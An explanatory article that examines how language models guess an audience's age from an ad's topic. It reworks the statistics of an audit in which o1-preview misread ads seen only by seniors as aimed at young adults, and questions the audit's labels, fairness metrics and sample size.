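# How language models guess an audience's age from a text's topic, and why they misplace some age groups

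## What it means to infer an audience's age from a text

Audience inference is the task of guessing from a message which group of people it is aimed at or reaches. Researchers and companies now use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this task, and age is one of the traits they ask about. For example, Islam and Goldwasser (2024), in *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs*, asked OpenAI's o1-preview model which age group a political ad on Meta's platforms targeted. The ad began, "Tell Rep. Schrader: Now is the time to go big on climate," and demanded a yes vote on the Build Back Better Act, a large American spending bill. The model answered 18 to 24, with the explanation that the ad targets "young adults passionate about climate action and eager to influence political decisions". Everyone in Meta's record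 of who saw the ad was 65 or older. The ad does not mention young people, and the model inferred an age from its subject, climate, and its request to lobby a congressman.

The Schrader ad comes from the climate-advertisement audit, a larger test in which the model did well on most ads but poorly on the few that only older people had seen. Its answer for the Schrader ad isn't necessarily wrong, though, because "whose ad is this?" can mean several things.

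### Meant for, seen by, written by

An ad's intended audience depends on whom the advertiser wanted to reach, and the closest record of that is the settings the advertiser chose when buying the ad. Meta lets advertisers set a minimum and a maximum age, and its *Basic Targeting* documentation gives 18 as the default minimum. In 2021 the company gave academics access to the targeting choices for what Meta (2021) described as more than 1.65 million political and social-issue ads from the three months before the 2020 US election. The data show the age, location and interests each advertiser selected, and whether the advertiser used an option to include or exclude people.

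Targeting settings are still an imperfect answer key. Suppose a campaign targets voters in one congressional district and leaves the age boxes blank. It has expressed no preference about age, so the right answer to "which age group is this for?" is "none in particular". If the campaign instead uploads a list of past donors who are mostly retired, the age boxes are still blank, even though it may know that it is writing mainly to retirees.

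*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) distinguishes the eligible audience, which the advertiser defines, from the actual audience, which the platform then selects from it. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains that this second selection happens mostly because budgets are generally too small to reach everyone eligible. Facebook therefore shows the ad to the people who best serve the advertiser's stated goal, such as clicks, and its own goals, such as time spent on the platform. As a result, an ad open to every adult can reach only older people, even if no one at the campaign wanted that.

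Here, a model's guess is checked against the delivery record, which shows who saw the ad. Meta's public archive of political ads breaks each ad's viewers down into six age ranges, from 18–24 to 65+. European law also distinguishes the intended audience from the actual one. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms must disclose whom an ad was and was not intended to reach, and separately how many people it did reach, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary in *The regulatory context* (2026).

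In the audit, Islam and Goldwasser used a prompt asking who "can be targeted" by an ad. They had only delivery records, so they scored the answers against who had seen the ad, and they acknowledge that the two groups may differ. The label "65+" on the Schrader ad is therefore strong evidence of who saw it, but only indirect evidence of whom its sender wanted to reach.

Author inference means guessing the traits of the person who wrote a text. For age, the right answer is the writer's age at the time of writing, which has to come from a record or an honest self-report. Such labels are scarce. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) cites one study that could find an age for 0.75% of Twitter users and another that could find one for 55% of bloggers. Some researchers have filled the gap by having annotators estimate ages from profiles and posts, which risks building the annotators'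 biases into the labels. Even when the label is accurate, people of the same age can be at different stages of life. A 19-year-old with a child and a full-time job probably writes about different things than a 19-year-old student.

Inferring the author's age is usually pointless for a political ad, because the author is an organisation and the age of the staff member who wrote the text doesn't matter. In a conversation with a chatbot, the author's age is the only one to infer, because the author is the user and the reader is software.

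*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction for gender, separating the person a text is about from the person it is addressed to and the person it is written as. Considering whom a text is about separately is useful for age too. One ad in the climate audit asked parents to sign a pledge about pollution from school buildings, to protect "your kids' future". The ad is about children but addressed to adults, so a guess based on the people mentioned would make the audience a generation too young.

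### What a text offers as evidence of age

The best evidence is an explicit mention. An ad for a retirement seminar, or one that opens "if you are over 65", more or less identifies the age group. Another ad in the audit invited people to apply for a summer internship with a climate group, and o1-preview reasonably assigned it to young adults. That assignment is still an inference, because a few people who change careers at 40 take internships.

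Explicit mentions of age are rare, so a guesser usually has to rely on weaker evidence. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) sorted 1.24 million messages that people in four countries had sent to ChatGPT. About a third contained personal information, and age made up only 1.5% of that third.

The usual substitute for an explicit mention of age is a topic cue, meaning a text's subject used as evidence about age. Topic cues have a real basis. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, analysed the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers and found that the typical subjects moved with age from school to college, then to work and family. On Twitter, *Predicting age groups of Twitter users based on language and metadata features* found that "school" pointed to the youngest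 group and "college" and "semester" to young adults. The distinction between a topic cue and an explicit mention is not always clear, because "my school" is close to a statement of age in a teenager's post but misleading in a teacher's.

Writing style is the other source of clues about age. The 2015 survey lists the usual markers: younger writers stretch words ("niiiice"), drop apostrophes, and use more slang and more "I", while older writers use more prepositions and more "we". Style becomes less useful as people age, so it is easier to tell a 15-year-old from a 20-year-old than a 40-year-old from a 45-year-old. The survey attributes this to adults converging on standard language to be taken seriously at work.

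*A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that in early research on blogs, content words were slightly more useful than style for guessing a writer's age group, and that the two together worked best. Topic should have a larger advantage over style when the goal is to guess the audience's age instead of the writer's, at least in advertising, because a campaign's copywriters produce much the same clean prose for every audience.

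Style carries some information about readers, because people adjust their writing to suit them. The same habit makes style unreliable evidence about writers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), the most formal and hedged of three exam answers came from the youngest student, a teenager writing for a teacher. Several models treated the formality as evidence of the author's age, when it reflected the occasion.

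### How researchers put the question to a model

Older systems for guessing age learned from thousands of labelled examples. With current language models, researchers mostly use zero-shot prompting, where they describe the task in ordinary words and paste in the text without giving any solved examples. This saves time and money, but any link the model makes between a subject and an age comes from its earlier training, not from data about the ads or users being studied.

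The audit's prompt was also a forced choice, meaning that it required one group as the answer and did not allow "unclear". It divided people aged 18 and over into young adults, early working age, late working age and senior citizens, with breaks at 25, 45 and 65. The model had to pick the most probable group, without giving neutral or multiple answers, and give a reason in 20 words.

Forcing a model to choose an age group makes scoring simple, and it can be fair when the text contains real evidence. When the text contains none, the model must still name a group and give a reason. Given an ad that says only that clean water matters, it would name an audience and sound confident. The alternative is to let the model abstain, which means declining to name a group because the text does not show it. Dinan and colleagues included this option in their gender labels, with an "unknown" category for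 texts like "Hello!" that contain no clues.

Listing the options also helps the model more than it may seem to. Lee asked models to match the three exam answers to three labels (a male of 17, a female of 28, a male of 45). Claude Fable 5, the best of the six models, matched the 17-year-old's answer correctly in 33 of 36 sessions. When it had to estimate the age without labels, it came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, only 26% of the time. Three short texts are too few to support a general figure, but the large drop suggests that much of the success under forced choice came from ruling out the other labels, so the score applies only to that set of options.

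### Stereotypes, base rates and the arithmetic of errors

An age stereotype is a belief linking a subject or trait to an age group, applied to individuals whether or not it fits them. It can misplace many people even when it is true on average, and it may be false on average too. The link between climate and youth, which o1-preview relied on for the Schrader ad, is weaker than it sounds. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) looked at who raised which subjects in PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Older participants brought up climate change more than younger ones did, and students brought it up less than people who were working or retired. The participants were writing to a chatbot, and many had been told to pick something controversial or close to their values, so we can't infer from this finding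 who reads climate ads. But it is a reason not to treat the subject as a sign of youth.

A base rate is the share of each age group in the population or sample before anyone reads the text. It matters because a guesser can score well by ignoring the text and always naming the largest group. In the blog research, a system sorting writers into three age groups was right 76.1% of the time. That is still good, but less impressive given that always naming the largest group would have been right 42.7% of the time. Base rates also depend on the question. Facebook's users, the people who saw a given ad, and the people who write to a chatbot all have different age mixes, and a zero-shot prompt typically includes none of them.

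Researchers use a confusion matrix to see where a model goes wrong. It is a table that counts how often the model chose each answer for each true age group. The example below uses invented counts for 100 ads and only three age groups.

| True audience | Model answers 18–24 | Model answers 25–64 | Model answers 65+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 25–64 | 6 | 52 | 2 | 60 |
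| 65+ | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 32 | 60 | 8 | 100 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 18 + 52 + 6 = 76, so the model's accuracy is 76%. Always answering "25–64" would score 60%. Accuracy alone leaves out most of what one would want to know about the model's performance.

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of a group's true members that the model assigns to that group. It is read along a row. Recall is 18 of 20, or 90%, for the youngest group and 6 of 20, or 30%, for the oldest.

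Precision uses the columns instead, and measures how often the model is right when it names a group. This model's "65+" answers are right 6 times out of 8, or 75%. Its "18–24" answers are right only 18 times out of 32, or about 56%; the other 14 ads were for older audiences.

The false positive rate for an age group is the share of ads aimed at other groups that the model wrongly assigns to it. For the youngest group, that is 14 of 80 ads, or 17.5%. For the oldest, it is 2 of 80, or 2.5%, mostly because the model rarely predicts "65+". A model that never predicted "65+" would have a false positive rate of zero for that group, but its recall would also be zero.

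In the bottom row, the model misplaced 14 ads for older people, and it assigned 8 of them to the youngest group rather than the neighbouring one. If the model were only imprecise about age, we would expect most errors to fall in the neighbouring group. The larger errors suggest that something in the texts biases the model's guesses toward younger audiences.

### Who makes these guesses

Outside auditors, such as researchers and regulators, perhaps have the clearest need to infer an audience's age from a text, because they mostly do not know how platforms target and deliver ads. Islam and Goldwasser propose using language models to reconstruct the targeting from an ad's text, which means inferring whom the ad was meant for.

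Advertisers and campaigns often have the reverse task. They already know which age group they want to reach, and they can ask a model to write for it. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) examined this case using the same four age groups as the audit. A model that associates climate activism with young people can apply that association when it writes for an age group as well as when it guesses one. Chatbot companies that sell advertising have a reason to guess the writer's age instead, since a user's messages may indicate which ads to show.

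A version of the problem also arises in publishing. *A Comparative Study of Feature Types for Age-Based Text Classification* (2020) sorts fiction into children's and adult books, a task meant to help libraries, recommendation services and parents. *Age Recommendation from Texts and Sentences for Children* (2023) estimates the suitable reader's age for each sentence, so that authors can check a draft as they write.

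Platforms that adapt their content to age need the user's own age, and getting it right matters most when the user may be a child. *TextAge* (Cheekati, 2024) presents a dataset that pairs sentences with the age of the person who produced them and marks whether that person was under 13. ChatGPT now estimates whether a user is under 18 to decide which protections to apply.

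## The climate-advertisement audit: ads for older people read as ads for the young

The Schrader ad is one of 121 climate ads that Islam and Goldwasser asked o1-preview to match to an age group. The model matched 104 of them correctly. It did best on ads that only people under 45 had seen, and worst on the six that only people aged 65 or over had seen. It matched two of those six correctly, assigned three to people aged 18 to 24, and assigned one to people aged 45 to 64. Six ads are far too few to show how models treat older people in general. But the model had to explain every answer, so there is some indication of what it took as evidence when it was wrong.

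### Where the 121 ads came from

The audit uses 21,372 ads that Islam, Zhang and Goldwasser released from an earlier project on climate campaigning. For *Analysis of Climate Campaigns on Social Media using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2023), they searched Meta's public ad archive for English-language ads aimed at the United States between January 2021 and January 2022. Their keywords included "climate change", "fracking" and "coal", and the search returned 88,022 ads. For each ad, the archive gives the text, the sponsor, the spending and the number of impressions (how many times the ad appeared on a screen). It also breaks the impressions down by gender, state and seven age bands, the youngest of which starts at 13.

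A search like this finds ads from both sides of the climate debate. The collection includes ads from ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute as well as from groups campaigning against fossil fuels. Islam and colleagues found that people over 65 were the main viewers of ads defending oil and gas, while ads for clean energy drew mostly viewers aged 25 to 34. Linking support for climate action with younger people therefore had some basis, at least in this collection. It still wouldn't justify the answer "18 to 24", because viewers aged 25 to 34 are in the audit's next age group up.

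Islam and Goldwasser kept an ad for the audit only if everyone who saw it was of one gender or in one age group, and dropped the rest. That left 227 ads. Of these, 106 had reached only women or only men, and 121 had reached a single age group:

- 25 ads reached only young adults (18–24).
- 82 reached only people of early working age (25–44).
- 8 reached only people of late working age (45–64).
- 6 reached only senior citizens (65+).

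About one ad in 177 passed the age filter, which kept only ads that reached a single age group. This gives each remaining ad an unambiguous label, but such ads are unusual, and findings about them may not hold for the other 21,000. The filter also left very few ads that reached people over 45.

### What the model had to go on

Islam and Goldwasser gave o1-preview only the text of each ad, inside the forced-choice prompt. The prompt omitted who paid for the ad, how much they spent and where it ran. A human analyst would probably look at the sponsor first, since a student network and a retirees' association can run ads with the same words.

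OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, in September 2024. It had trained the model by reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before answering. Islam and Goldwasser ran o1-preview with its default settings. Newer models have since replaced it, so the results describe how one model behaved in 2024.

One ad applauded Formula 1 for switching to sustainable biofuel. The model predicted an audience aged 25 to 44, on the grounds that this group "likely has disposable income and a strong interest in sustainability and motorsports". Another ad thanked people for investing in Colorado's state parks, wildlife and forests. The model predicted 45 to 64, a group that would "value economic and environmental sustainability". Both answers matched the viewing record, though neither ad mentions an age or a stage of life. The model seems to have relied on generalisations about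 what people of a certain age care about and can afford, as it did when it got the senior ads wrong.

The explanations need some caution, because a model can produce a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

### The results by age group

This is the confusion matrix for age, rebuilt from the errors that Islam and Goldwasser list for each group.

| Who saw the ad | Model answers young (18–24) | Early working (25–44) | Late working (45–64) | Senior (65+) | Total |
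|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 22 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Early working | 4 | 74 | 4 | 0 | 82 |
| Late working | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Senior | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 29 | 78 | 12 | 2 | 121 |

The diagonal adds up to 104 out of 121, or 85.95%, which is the accuracy the paper reports for age. One cell differs from the published results: the 74 correct answers for the early working group. The paper lists 75 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, which makes 83, one more than the group contains. Its total of 104 correct answers and its recall of 0.90 for this group both fit 74.

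The misprint also affects the overall accuracy of 88.55% in the abstract of the 2024 draft. That figure is 201 correct answers out of 227, and with 74 in place of 75 it becomes 200 out of 227, or 88.1%. The difference is trivial, but a bigger problem is that the overall figure also includes the 106 ads that the model sorted by gender, where it had only two options and got 90.57% right. The better figure for age is 85.95%.

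Even that number mostly reflects the early working group, which supplies two-thirds of the ads. The paper therefore also reports a macro-averaged F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall for one group:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro average gives each group equal weight, however few ads it has. From the table, F1 is 0.81 for the young, 0.925 for early working age, 0.60 for late working age and 0.50 for seniors. These average 0.71, matching the published 71%. The drop from 86% to 71% comes from the two oldest groups, which have only 14 ads between them but make up half of the macro average.

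The pattern of errors is more informative than either score. On ads aimed at the groups under 65, the model made 13 errors, and 12 of them were off by only one age group. On ads for seniors it made four errors, and in three of them it skipped both middle groups and chose the youngest. The size of these errors matters more than their direction, because no older group exists and the model could only guess too young. Ordinary imprecision about age would mostly produce errors of one group, like those on the ads for younger people.

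### How hard the task was

Islam and Goldwasser gave the same ads to two other models, Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2. The table adds a fourth guesser that answers "early working" for every ad.

| Guesser | Correct out of 121 | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 104 | 85.95% | 71.00% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 90 | 74.38% | 48.68% |
| Always "early working" | 82 | 67.8% | 20.2% |
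| Llama 3 | 71 | 58.68% | 36.84% |

Llama 3 made more mistakes on age than the constant answer, which puts every ad in the largest group. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the models weren't told that two-thirds of the ads belonged to one group. Llama 3 also beats the constant answer on macro F1, which penalizes ignoring three of the four groups. Its accuracy on gender was 80.19%, much higher than on age, as one would expect with two options instead of four.

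o1-preview classified 22 more ads correctly than the constant answer would have. It misclassified 8 early working ads, which the constant answer would have got right, but correctly classified 30 ads from the other groups. The text of these ads therefore contains usable evidence of who saw them, and the model picked up a good deal of it. Only 2 of those 30 ads were from the senior group.

### Three measures of fairness

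Islam and Goldwasser also scored the model on three measures from research on algorithmic fairness: equal opportunity, predictive equality and demographic parity. Researchers designed these for models whose decision is separate from the groups being compared. Typically the model makes a yes-or-no decision about people, such as whether to detain a defendant before trial, and the measures compare how it treats different groups, such as races. In the audit, the age group is itself what the model has to guess, so Islam and Goldwasser took each age group in turn and counted "the model named this group" as a yes.

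In the formulas below, Y is the age group that saw the ad, Ŷ is the group the model predicted, and g is the group being scored.

Equal opportunity comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and requires equal true positive rates. If a bank's model approves loans, for instance, people who would repay should have the same chance of approval whatever group they belong to. The audit's version is the true positive rate for each age group, which is the same as recall:

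true positive rate for g = P(Ŷ = g | Y = g)

Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates. In the detention example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), it looks only at defendants who would have committed no violent crime after release, and requires judges to detain the same share of them in every racial group. The audit's version is:

false positive rate for g = P(Ŷ = g | Y ≠ g)

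A racial group's false positive rate measures errors on members of that group, whereas the senior false positive rate in the audit measures errors on the 115 ads that seniors did not see. That rate is zero, but it doesn't show how well the model handled seniors' own ads. The harm to seniors appears in the young group's false positive rate, where misread senior ads account for 3 of the 7 errors.

Demographic parity is where the audit departs furthest from common usage. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, from the user guide to a software toolkit for checking models, illustrates the usual meaning with a program that screens résumés. Parity holds if the program selects the same proportion of applicants from each group. The toolkit condenses this into one number for the whole model, the demographic parity ratio:

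lowest selection rate of any group / highest selection rate of any group

Islam and Goldwasser use the same name for a different quantity, which they report separately for each age group. They don't spell out the formula, but the published values match this one:

number of ads for which the model named g / number of ads that g saw

For seniors that is 2/6, or 0.33. The same division reproduces their other age figures and both of their gender figures.

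| Age group | Ads it saw | Times the model named it | Audit's "parity ratio" | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 25 | 29 | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Early working | 82 | 78 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Late working | 8 | 12 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Senior | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The model answered "young" for 88% of the ads that young adults saw, 5% of the early working ads, none of the late working ads and 50% of the senior ads. The usual definition of demographic parity, which Fairlearn uses, would require these four rates to be equal. That would make little sense here, because a model that met the requirement would be guessing without regard to age.

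The audit's ratio is a reasonable check on whether the model names a group too often or too rarely, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A model that called six ads "senior" and was wrong every time would score a perfect 1. The ratio equals recall divided by precision, and the model's precision for seniors was 100%, so its ratio for seniors is the same as its recall. The paper presents the two values of 0.33 as two signs of bias against seniors, but both reflect the same result, that the model found two of the six ads for seniors.

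The gender results contain an error that matters more than the misprint in the age results. The model assigned 7 of the 47 men's ads to women, a false positive rate of about 15% for "female". The paper reports this rate as 7%, which understates the imbalance between men and women.

Islam and Goldwasser seem to have changed their minds about how strong their evidence on seniors is. The abstract of the 2024 draft named both seniors and men as groups the model classified poorly. The abstract of the final version, published in November 2025 in the proceedings of the language-technology conference EMNLP, named only men. But their slides from the same month still list a "significant bias against seniors".

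### The four misread ads

One of the four is the Schrader ad, in which nothing about the request to lobby a congressman is specific to the young.

Another misread ad described the Hebrew University Center for Climate Science as "established in Israel to fight climate change worldwide". The model answered 18 to 24, explaining that the ad targets "university-age students interested in climate science". This is the most understandable of the four mistakes, because universities do advertise to students, but they also advertise to donors and alumni, who tend to be older. The ad describes the centre's purpose, as the opening of a request for money might, and does not invite anyone to enrol.

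The ad with the fewest clues about age read, "Get clean water and pollution-free electricity to all of America." The model again chose 18 to 24, and described the audience as "environmentally conscious young adults". Clean water and electricity interest people of every age, so the right answer was that the text doesn't indicate an age group, but the prompt didn't allow that answer. The forced choice doesn't explain why the model picked the youngest group, since a model with no evidence and no preconceptions would have had little reason to do so.

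The remaining ad came from a candidate who called Pennsylvania "the single most competitive Senate race of 2022". The model guessed 45 to 64, citing "working families, anti-celebrity politics, and referencing the Trump Era". It was off by one age group, though the mention of working families is at least weak evidence that the audience still works. Islam and Goldwasser add that people often associate political campaigns with the 45 to 64 age range. If so, the model inferred a middle-aged audience from the topic of electoral politics, just as it had inferred a young one from climate.

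Some of the errors on other age groups fit the same pattern. An ad that urged people to "Take Action Now to Fight Climate Change!" by planting a tree in California had reached only people aged 25 to 44, but the model assigned it to young adults, whom it described as "often more environmentally active". The model made the opposite error with an ad about the growth of wind power in Texas, which discussed energy production and made no call to action. That ad had reached only young adults, but the model assigned it to the early working-age group, which it described as "likely investing in sustainable energy options".

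Islam and Goldwasser offer four reasons for the senior errors. Two of them are much the same, that the model associated climate and sustainability with the young and that it relied on stereotypes, and the explanations support them. The third is that the ads contained no wording specific to older people. This is true, and it helps explain why the stereotype had so much influence, since nothing in the text contradicted it. The fourth, that the model may be unable to pick up subtler cues, is speculation, because they did not examine the model's internals.

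These results do not prove that the ads' subject caused the errors. A direct test would replace the climate bill in the Schrader ad with one on, say, prescription drug prices, keep everything else the same, and check whether the answer changed. The audit did not include such a test. Base rates are another possible explanation, although a model that simply preferred the most common answer would have assigned the senior ads to the early working group, and none were assigned there.

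### What it took for the model to answer "senior"

The model answered "senior" for two of 121 ads and was right both times. Its explanation for one mentioned SilverSneakers and Silver&Fit, fitness programmes for older people. Its explanation for the other cited the danger COVID-19 posed to seniors. Both cues come close to an explicit mention of age.

The model answered "young" much more readily. It did so 29 times and was wrong 7 times, and a general appeal about clean water was enough to prompt that answer. It appears to have answered "senior" only when an ad came close to stating an age, whereas an environmental subject could be enough for "young", though two "senior" answers are too few to be sure. Under such a rule, the model would easily place an older person who sees ads about fitness classes for retirees, but would almost never correctly place one who sees ads about climate legislation.

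### Themes drawn from the correct answers

Islam and Goldwasser then used a language model to summarise the explanations for each age group as a theme with several aspects. Two experts checked the results and agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Age group | Theme | Some of its aspects | Correct answers behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Activism and environmental consciousness | Passion for climate action, desire for immediate change | 22 |
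| Early working | Proactive and responsible mindset | Disposable income, careers, concern for children's future | 74 |
| Late working | Responsibilities and concerns | Home ownership, voting, the economy | 6 |
| Senior | Health and safety concerns | Wellness programmes, vulnerability | 2 |

The audit drew its themes only from the model's explanations of correct answers. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid learning from mistakes, but it causes a problem with the theme for seniors. Half of the ads that only seniors saw were about climate or clean energy. The model guessed the wrong age group for all of those, so they were excluded, and the theme for seniors is based on the two ads about health. The procedure can only find that advertisers talk to older people about health, because an ad about anything else was unlikely to be included.

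In the abstract, Islam and Goldwasser nonetheless present the themes as facts about advertising, writing that young adults "are primarily targeted through messages emphasizing activism and environmental consciousness". The themes summarise what o1-preview wrote when it guessed correctly. This matters less for young adults, because the ads themselves support the theme. Islam and Goldwasser counted the most frequent phrases in the ads, and "declare climate emergency" appeared ten times in the 25 ads for young adults. Several of the other common phrases ("climate emergency need", "emergency need bold", "bold climate leaders") look like overlapping pieces of a single sentence, so one campaign may have supplied a good part of these ads. The six ads for seniors were too few for a similar count.

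The themes also overlap. Environmental consciousness is part of the theme for the young and a listed aspect of the one for early working age, and some form of political engagement appears in every group's theme except that of seniors. When GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, assigned texts to one of the four age themes, its choices matched human judgement 68.56% of the time, compared with 88.67% for the gender themes.

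The larger collection of 21,372 ads gives better evidence of what older people see. In *Discovering Latent Themes in Social Media Messaging*, Islam and Goldwasser (2024) used GPT-4 to help sort the same ads by theme, and looked at which themes went to which ages in Texas and California. They warn that this kind of reading is partly subjective, and the comparison covers only two states. In California, the ads for people under 25 were mostly about protecting the environment and frequently mentioned young people and the climate movement, much as o1-preview would have predicted. The ads for Californians aged 55 and over often opposed a solar plant because it might harm wildlife. But in Texas, the leading theme for people aged 55 and over was support for climate policy, and the names that came up most were members of Congress and the Citizens' Climate Lobby, a group that organises volunteers to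 press politicians for climate laws. The Schrader ad, which asked readers to press a congressman for a climate bill, resembles these Texas ads.

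## Whether the audit's labels and sample support its conclusion

The audit's finding about older people depends on six ads that Islam and Goldwasser describe as targeted at senior citizens because only people aged 65 or over saw them. The finding could fail because the ads were not meant for seniors, or because six ads are too few to support much of a conclusion about the model.

### How an ad can reach only older people

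The simplest explanation for an ad that only people over 65 saw is that the advertiser set the minimum age to 65, but an ad open to every adult can also end up with such an audience if very few people see it. Suppose 30% of the people who might see an ad are over 65 and the platform picks viewers at random. The chance that every viewer is over 65 is then 30% for an ad with one viewer, 2.7% with three, and about 6 in a million with ten. If 200 of the 21,372 ads in the original collection had three viewers each, chance alone would produce about five that only people over 65 saw, nearly as many as the audit found.

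The paper does not report how many views the six ads received. Checking Meta's archive would only partly answer this question, because it gives impressions as ranges and one person can account for several impressions, as Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*.

The platform also affects who sees an ad, because ads compete in an auction for each slot on a user's screen. The winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the advertiser's bid with Facebook's estimates of how well the ad performs and how relevant this user will find it. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), researchers ran a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad at the same time, with the same budget and no gender targeting. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90%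 women. Most of the difference came from the images. In a further test, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine images almost transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The images still reached different audiences, so Facebook's software must have been classifying them itself.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect for age in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They had Facebook build an audience from 11,000 random American users, which they expected to be roughly balanced by age, and targeted several job ads at it. The ad for jobs in artificial intelligence went almost entirely to people under 35, and the ad for supermarket jobs went mostly to people aged 35 and over.

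In another experiment, researchers gave Facebook lists of voters, asked it to find similar users, and showed those users a plain ad for Google's search engine. When half the voters on the list were 18 to 24 and half were 65 or over, seniors made up at most 2% of the people who saw the ad. Even a list of only seniors produced an audience that was at most 66% seniors. Part of this skew probably arose when Facebook built the audience, before it delivered any ads.

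These results support the audit's labels for ads with many viewers but cast doubt on them for ads with few. They show that the platform can determine the age of an ad's viewers when the advertiser has no preference. But none of the experiments produced an audience of seniors alone, so if thousands of people saw an ad and all of them were over 65, the advertiser almost certainly set an age limit. A small audience could be all seniors without one. If the platform skews delivery so that 80% of likely viewers are seniors, the chance that the first five viewers are all seniors is about one in three.

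In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used records of both targeting and delivery for 81,549 ads from the 2021 German election. The ages each party reached differed from the ages it had targeted by 4.6 to 6.4 years, measured as the average distance one age distribution would have to shift to match the other. Every party reached a younger audience than it had targeted, except the far-right AfD, which generally reached an older one. If American climate ads were delivered similarly, many ads meant for seniors would have reached some younger people too, and the audit's filter would have removed those ads.

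Sankaranarayanan, Hemberg and colleagues found in *Is the Facebook Ad Algorithm a Climate Discourse Influencer?* that Facebook's delivery of climate ads also favoured certain locations and demographic groups, partly because of the image in the ad, and did not always follow the targeting that the advertiser had requested. Since o1-preview was given only the text of each ad, it may have been missing an image that helped determine who saw the ad.

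### The case for the labels

Islam and Goldwasser defend their labels by saying that Meta's transparency studies treat an ad as "effectively exclusive" when at least 95% of its impressions come from one group. They cite no source for this rule. They add that such ads "deliver the same real-world exposure as explicit targeting". That is true, but in their abstract they say they are testing whether models can predict "the intended demographic targets", which depend on whom the advertiser meant to reach.

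Who saw an ad can be good evidence of whom the advertiser meant to reach, if the pattern is common enough. *Evolution of Digital Advertising Strategies during the 2020 US Presidential Primary* (2020) covers 571,705 ads from presidential campaigns, 45% of which reached people in only one state. The researchers concluded that the campaigns had chosen the states deliberately, because Facebook's software was unlikely to limit an ad to one state based on relevance alone. In the climate collection, only 0.6% of the ads reached a single age group, which could plausibly have happened by accident.

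Still, 49.7% of ads in the sample behind *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* had some form of age targeting, so some of the six ads may well have had it too.

Islam has since described this kind of data more cautiously. In *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, Brady and Islam (2025) call it "audience exposure" because it doesn't necessarily reflect the advertiser's criteria. Researchers should also be able to check the audit's labels against the targeting data that Meta shares with them, which now covers ads from August 2020 onwards. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (Kubinec and Mahajan, 2025) used this data to study climate ads.

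If such a check found that the Schrader ad was open to all adults, the model's answer of 18 to 24 would still be unjustified, because the right answer would be "no particular age". Doubts about the labels therefore weaken the claim that the model misses ads meant for seniors more than the claim that it too readily assumes climate ads are for the young.

### What six ads can show

To see how much the model's 33% recall for seniors could owe to luck, we can calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true recall values that fit the result. The textbook method takes the observed share and adds and subtracts a margin based on the bell curve. For two out of six, it gives a range from −4% to 71%, and a negative recall is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

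[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of ads, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 2/6 and n = 6, the formula gives (0.653 ± 0.495) / 1.640, so the model might recognise anywhere from about 10% to 70% of ads of this kind.

Islam and Goldwasser also tested whether the model's recall for each age group was better than random guessing among the four options, which would be right 25% of the time. A guesser would get at least two of the six senior ads right with this probability:

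1 − 0.75⁶ − 6 × 0.25 × 0.75⁵ = 0.466

Recall alone can't distinguish the model's performance on seniors from guessing, although it can for each of the other groups. The model's two "senior" answers are evidence that it wasn't guessing, because both were right, and two answers placed at random among the 121 ads would both fall on senior ads only about once in 480 attempts.

The paper's main statistical evidence of a disparity is a comparison between seniors and young adults.

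| Who saw the ad | Model correct | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young (18–24) | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Senior (65+) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 7 | 31 |

Islam and Goldwasser used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference in recall by its standard error. The standard error uses the recall for both groups together, 24/31 or 0.774:

Z = (0.880 − 0.333) / √(0.774 × 0.226 × (1/25 + 1/6)) = 2.88

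The gap in recall between the two groups has a p-value of 0.004. If the model's true recall were the same for both groups, a gap this large would appear about four times in a thousand.

That p-value relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor here because recall on six ads can take only seven values. By a common rule of thumb, each cell of the table should have an expected count of at least five, but the expected number of wrong answers for seniors is only 1.4 (6 × 7/31). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The "CLT" is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for large samples.

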